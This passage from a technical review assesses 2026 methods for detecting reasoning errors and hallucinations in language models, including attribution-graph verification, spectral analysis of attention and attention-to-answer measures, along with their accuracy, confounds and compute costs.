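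CRV's list of numbers includes the model's confidence, but that doesn't account for most of its success. Removing the group of numbers that contains confidence lowered the AUROC on arithmetic only from 0.92 to 0.90. Text length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The total count of active features was one of the numbers that best distinguished right from wrong steps on GSM8K. Each token can activate at most 128 features per layer, so this total should grow with the amount of text. The paper doesn't compare CRV with a length-only baseline.

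CRV can also predict errors before the model writes the step. Using the graph from the end of the previous step, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on arithmetic and 0.70 on GSM8K. The GSM8K score is the same when the graph is taken after the step, so on word problems CRV may be detecting that the step is hard rather than that the model made a mistake in carrying it out.

Even so, CRV would raise many false alarms because wrong steps are rare. On GSM8K, 6.6 percent of steps are wrong. To catch 95 percent of them, CRV would also have to flag 80 percent of the right steps, and fewer than 8 percent of the flagged steps would be wrong. On arithmetic, where only 1.2 percent of steps are wrong, catching the same share of them would mean that about 3 percent of flagged steps were wrong, despite the AUROC of 0.92.

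The graphs may be more useful for debugging. When the model evaluated $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, it multiplied 14 by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced it to a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected a second error by strengthening a feature. Two chosen examples don't show how often this would work, but they connect particular errors to features that researchers can change.

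### Attention as a network

Several 2026 detectors treat the whole attention matrix as a network, with tokens as points and attention weights as link strengths, and summarise how it is connected using its eigenvalues. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) averages the heads in each layer of Llama 3 8B before computing eigenvalues, and shows visibly different curves for 200 valid and 200 false outputs. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) applies related measures to models that call software tools, and finds higher spectral entropy, a measure of disorder, in faulty calls. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) uses the 16 leading eigenvalues from each selected head. Its detector often, but not consistently, matches or beats an earlier one, LapEigvals.

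*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the eigenvalues in LapEigvals have a simple interpretation. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry measures the attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The largest eigenvalues therefore mostly correspond to attention sinks.

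*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of such detectors by as much as 0.28. The paper's main measure, conductance, is low when attention passes through a bottleneck and high when attention is diffuse. It still reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84 after the control.

False answers were associated with bottlenecks on HaluEval, a general test set, but with diffuse attention on MedHallu, a medical one. A detector tuned on HaluEval would tend to rate MedHallu's false answers as more likely to be correct than its true ones, so users would need labelled examples from each new task.

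Dahlem and colleagues also prove that a large class of these measures can't distinguish an attention matrix from its mirror image, in which every link runs the other way. That matters less for ordinary language models, because their tokens never attend to later tokens. A greater obstacle to diagnosis is that eigenvalues don't identify which tokens belong to the question, so they can't show that the model neglected a premise.

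### Looking at the right option

Attention to the right answer also predicts success only modestly. In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of visual puzzles, such as paper folding and mental rotation, for models that accept images. On 200 puzzles, they measured how much attention went to the picture of the correct option while the model wrote its reasoning. They used only the last layer and averaged over heads.

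This attention had a correlation of 0.34 with answering correctly, which rose to 0.41 after the researchers adjusted for background attention. If the scores are roughly normal, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 and 0.74. In wrong answers, the chosen option received hardly more attention than the correct one (0.18 against 0.17), which suggests that the model doesn't simply attend to whichever option it is about to choose.

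The measure can't serve as a detector, because computing it requires knowing the correct option. Sinha and colleagues also don't compare it with confidence or length. Some of the figures conflict too. Given the positive correlation, one would expect above-average accuracy on the quarter of puzzles with the most attention to the correct option, but the model solved 35.7 percent of them, compared with 43.5 percent (87 of 200) overall.

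### What it takes to run a detector

| Detector | Largest model tested | Needs labelled answers? | Tested before the answer is finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Probe | Llama-2 70B | Yes | Yes, before it begins |
| Attention spread | Qwen3-32B | Only to set a threshold | No |
| CRV | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes, before each step |

All these detectors need access to the model's internal states. Someone who uses a model only through a company's online service can't run them, although the company could.

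The methods differ widely in how much computation they need. Measuring attention spread adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model, if the software exposes the attention weights. Many fast implementations never store them. Storing them all would be impractical for long traces, since a model with 1,024 heads computes about 550 billion weights for 32,768 tokens, which take up 1.1 terabytes at two bytes each. A detector based on raw attention can avoid this by reducing each row to a few numbers and discarding the rest. Saliency with a separate loss for each token can't be made to run with so little computation, because it requires backward passes.

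CRV requires the most compute. Its transcoders took 32 high-end GPUs to train, and another model would need its own transcoders. Each reasoning step also needs a graph of up to 4,096 features. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much compute for routine checking.

There is little evidence from large models. Of the three methods, only SAT Probe was tested on a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and its questions required recall rather than reasoning. Predicting errors from only the first half of the layers also worked less well in the 70B model than in the smaller ones.

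The tests of SAT Probe and attention spread used one answer per question, so both detectors may partly be recognising hard questions. It is unclear whether either could pick the best of several answers to the same question.

A developer deciding whether to adopt a flow score could train a simple predictor on confidence and token count, then add the flow score and test both versions on a new task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did part of this when they combined attention with confidence, but they tested the combined predictor on familiar kinds of question.
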